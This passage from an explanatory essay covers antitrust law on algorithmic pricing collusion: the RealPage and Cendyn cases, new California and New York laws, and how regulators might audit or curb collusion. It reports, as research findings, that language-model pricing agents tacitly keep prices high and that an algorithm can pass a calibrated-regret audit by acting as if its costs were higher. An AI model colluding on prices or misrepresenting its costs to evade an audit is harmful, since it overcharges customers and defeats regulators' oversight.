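Under competition law, whether a high price is illegal depends mostly on how sellers arrived at it. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who phone each other to fix a price violate it, but those who only watch and follow each other's prices generally don't. European law makes a similar distinction. Prompers, Ford and colleagues at the law firm Linklaters explain in *Agentic AI* (2026) that purely parallel conduct isn't itself unlawful. They add that a firm can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming its algorithm, because European Commission guidelines treat the algorithm as under the firm's control.

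If two sellers' separate pricing programs learned to keep prices high, the sellers would probably be acting legally. The American cases instead concern competitors that use the same vendor's software.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued over pricing software that several competing hotels used. According to the law firm Steptoe, the trial court dismissed the case because the software relied largely on public data and the hotels didn't have to follow its recommendations. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in August 2025. It held that competitors' use of the same vendor, followed by higher prices, was not enough to require antitrust scrutiny, and that the law "requires a causal link between the contested agreement and an anticompetitive restraint".

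The Department of Justice alleged that landlords gave RealPage non-public information about their rents, knowing that competitors did the same, and that the company's software used this information to recommend rents to all of them. The department conceded that landlords rejected most of the recommendations for new leases. According to Steptoe, the court in a parallel class action by renters refused to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal but let the renters try to prove that it harmed competition.

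Most of this litigation has ended in settlements, so the courts have not settled the main question:

- **Renters.** A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 2026 filing that Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes.
- **Federal government.** RealPage has settled, but a group of states argues that its own claims survive, as Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports. Several landlords had earlier agreed to stop using pricing products that draw on competitors' confidential data.
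- **Other attorneys general.** Four states and the District of Columbia may seek fines and injunctions but not damages for residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District's case was due for trial in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* has no new one).

Two states have gone further by passing laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm that relies on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing anyone to adopt such an algorithm's recommended prices. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to start a case, because they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

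New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to housing. Multifamily Dive calls it the first statewide ban on using pricing algorithms to set rents. According to Newsday, it covers any software that recommends rents, renewal terms, other parts of a lease or how full a building should be. RealPage sued, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech. According to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026), the state replied that the recommendations create a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common vendor.

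A federal judge then temporarily blocked enforcement of part of the law, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win on free speech grounds (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). New York has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

### What a regulator could test

Auditors can learn little about the resulting prices from sellers' prompts and model names, though collecting the algorithms is a natural first step. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit also has to cover how a seller deploys its model, including what history the model receives and how often it sets prices. Nor could auditors settle the matter by relying on a model's own answer, such as GPT-4's "no" when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a merchant to collude.

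A regulator with working copies of the sellers' systems could, for instance, run a simulation that replaces one seller with a separately trained program. If the price collapses, as it did for the Q-learners, the original price depended on the pair's shared history. If prices stay high, the test doesn't rule out coordination between language models, because they may price the same way in any market they enter. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the two sellers had different instructions, and Keppo and colleagues found them with models of different sizes.

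Another approach is to audit the record of prices, which doesn't require a copy of the program. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) builds on an audit proposed in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) and uses a measure called calibrated regret. For each price a seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more the seller would have earned by charging a better one on those occasions, with its rivals' prices unchanged. In the market above, a seller that always charges 1.92, as its rival does, earns 33.8 per period but could have earned 41.2, so its regret is 7.4. If both charge 1.47, the regret is zero.

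This audit needs no evidence of an agreement or a threat, so it is well suited to detecting tacit coordination. However, the auditor has to know the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues show that an algorithm can pass by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. In the example, the seller would have to behave as if each item cost 1.53 to make instead of 1, which would make 1.92 its best price. An auditor with access to invoices should notice the difference. This would be harder to detect for a hotel room or an airline seat, where even the owner may be unsure what one more customer costs.

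*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) objects that audits after the fact detect collusion but don't prevent it. A large enough fine for failing an audit could still deter sellers, but by the time a seller failed one, customers would already have paid the high prices.

Courts and legislatures have mostly chosen to limit shared data. This makes sense for confidential information such as the rents in signed leases, which customers never see anyway. The experiments give this approach some support, since prices in Keppo and colleagues' market rose only 7% when one seller had less data about the other. But *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* cites evidence that making it harder for sellers to observe each other weakens collusion only modestly. A petrol station also can't hide its prices from a competitor across the road without hiding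 them from drivers.

The regulator could instead limit the price itself, however the sellers arrived at it. This would protect customers from high prices that break no existing law, but the regulator would again need to know the sellers' costs. If each unit costs 1.20, two honest competitors in the simulated market will charge about 1.65. If each unit costs 1, that same price is 39% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A regulator that sees only the price can't tell these cases apart, and a cap based on too low a cost estimate could drive honest sellers out of the market.

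It might be easier to break up the pair by requiring sellers to retrain their programs separately or by helping a new competitor enter. This should work, at least for a while, on programs that have adapted to one partner. Calvano's sellers needed tens of thousands of periods to start coordinating again after a change of partner. Language models reached high prices within 300 periods, so they might resume coordinating much sooner.

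### Why sellers shouldn't have to explain themselves to rivals

In bridge, what partners have learned about each other from playing together counts as part of their agreement, and they must disclose it even if they have never discussed it. By that standard, two sellers have an implicit understanding if each has learned that the other matches price cuts. Competition law usually lets them act on that understanding without disclosing it.

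Bridge can define agreements broadly because partners only have to explain a permitted understanding and can then go on using it. A competition authority that treated sellers' experience of each other as an agreement would have to forbid them to use that experience, but a seller can't forget how its rival reacts. An order to ignore rivals' prices would also stop a seller from undercutting them.

Another problem with disclosure is that publishing a seller's pricing rule would mainly help the rival it might coordinate with. Customers could do little with the information. A driver who learns that the only two petrol stations in town match each other's price cuts still has to buy from one of them. In bridge, by contrast, explaining a bid mainly helps the opponents defend themselves, because the bidder's partner already knows what it means.

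Suppose seller A doesn't know whether B would respond to a price cut. If B never responds, A can charge 1.66 and earn 41.2 indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.95, cutting pays unless A thinks there is at least a 41% chance that B will retaliate permanently. If A puts the chance at 30%, it will cut its price and customers will benefit. But if B has to publish its algorithm, and A sees that it always retaliates, A will keep its price at 1.92.

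A rule requiring sellers to disclose their pricing algorithms could give them cover for announcing threats to one another. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to publish anything about their algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs might see publication as a way of communicating with competitors. Regulators should therefore inspect algorithms confidentially.

Telling customers that an algorithm set their price is much safer, because it gives a rival almost no idea of how the seller would respond to a price cut. A separate New York law requires businesses to tell customers this when the algorithm used their personal data. In October 2025, a federal court dismissed a free-speech challenge to the requirement, according to the law firm Clark Hill.
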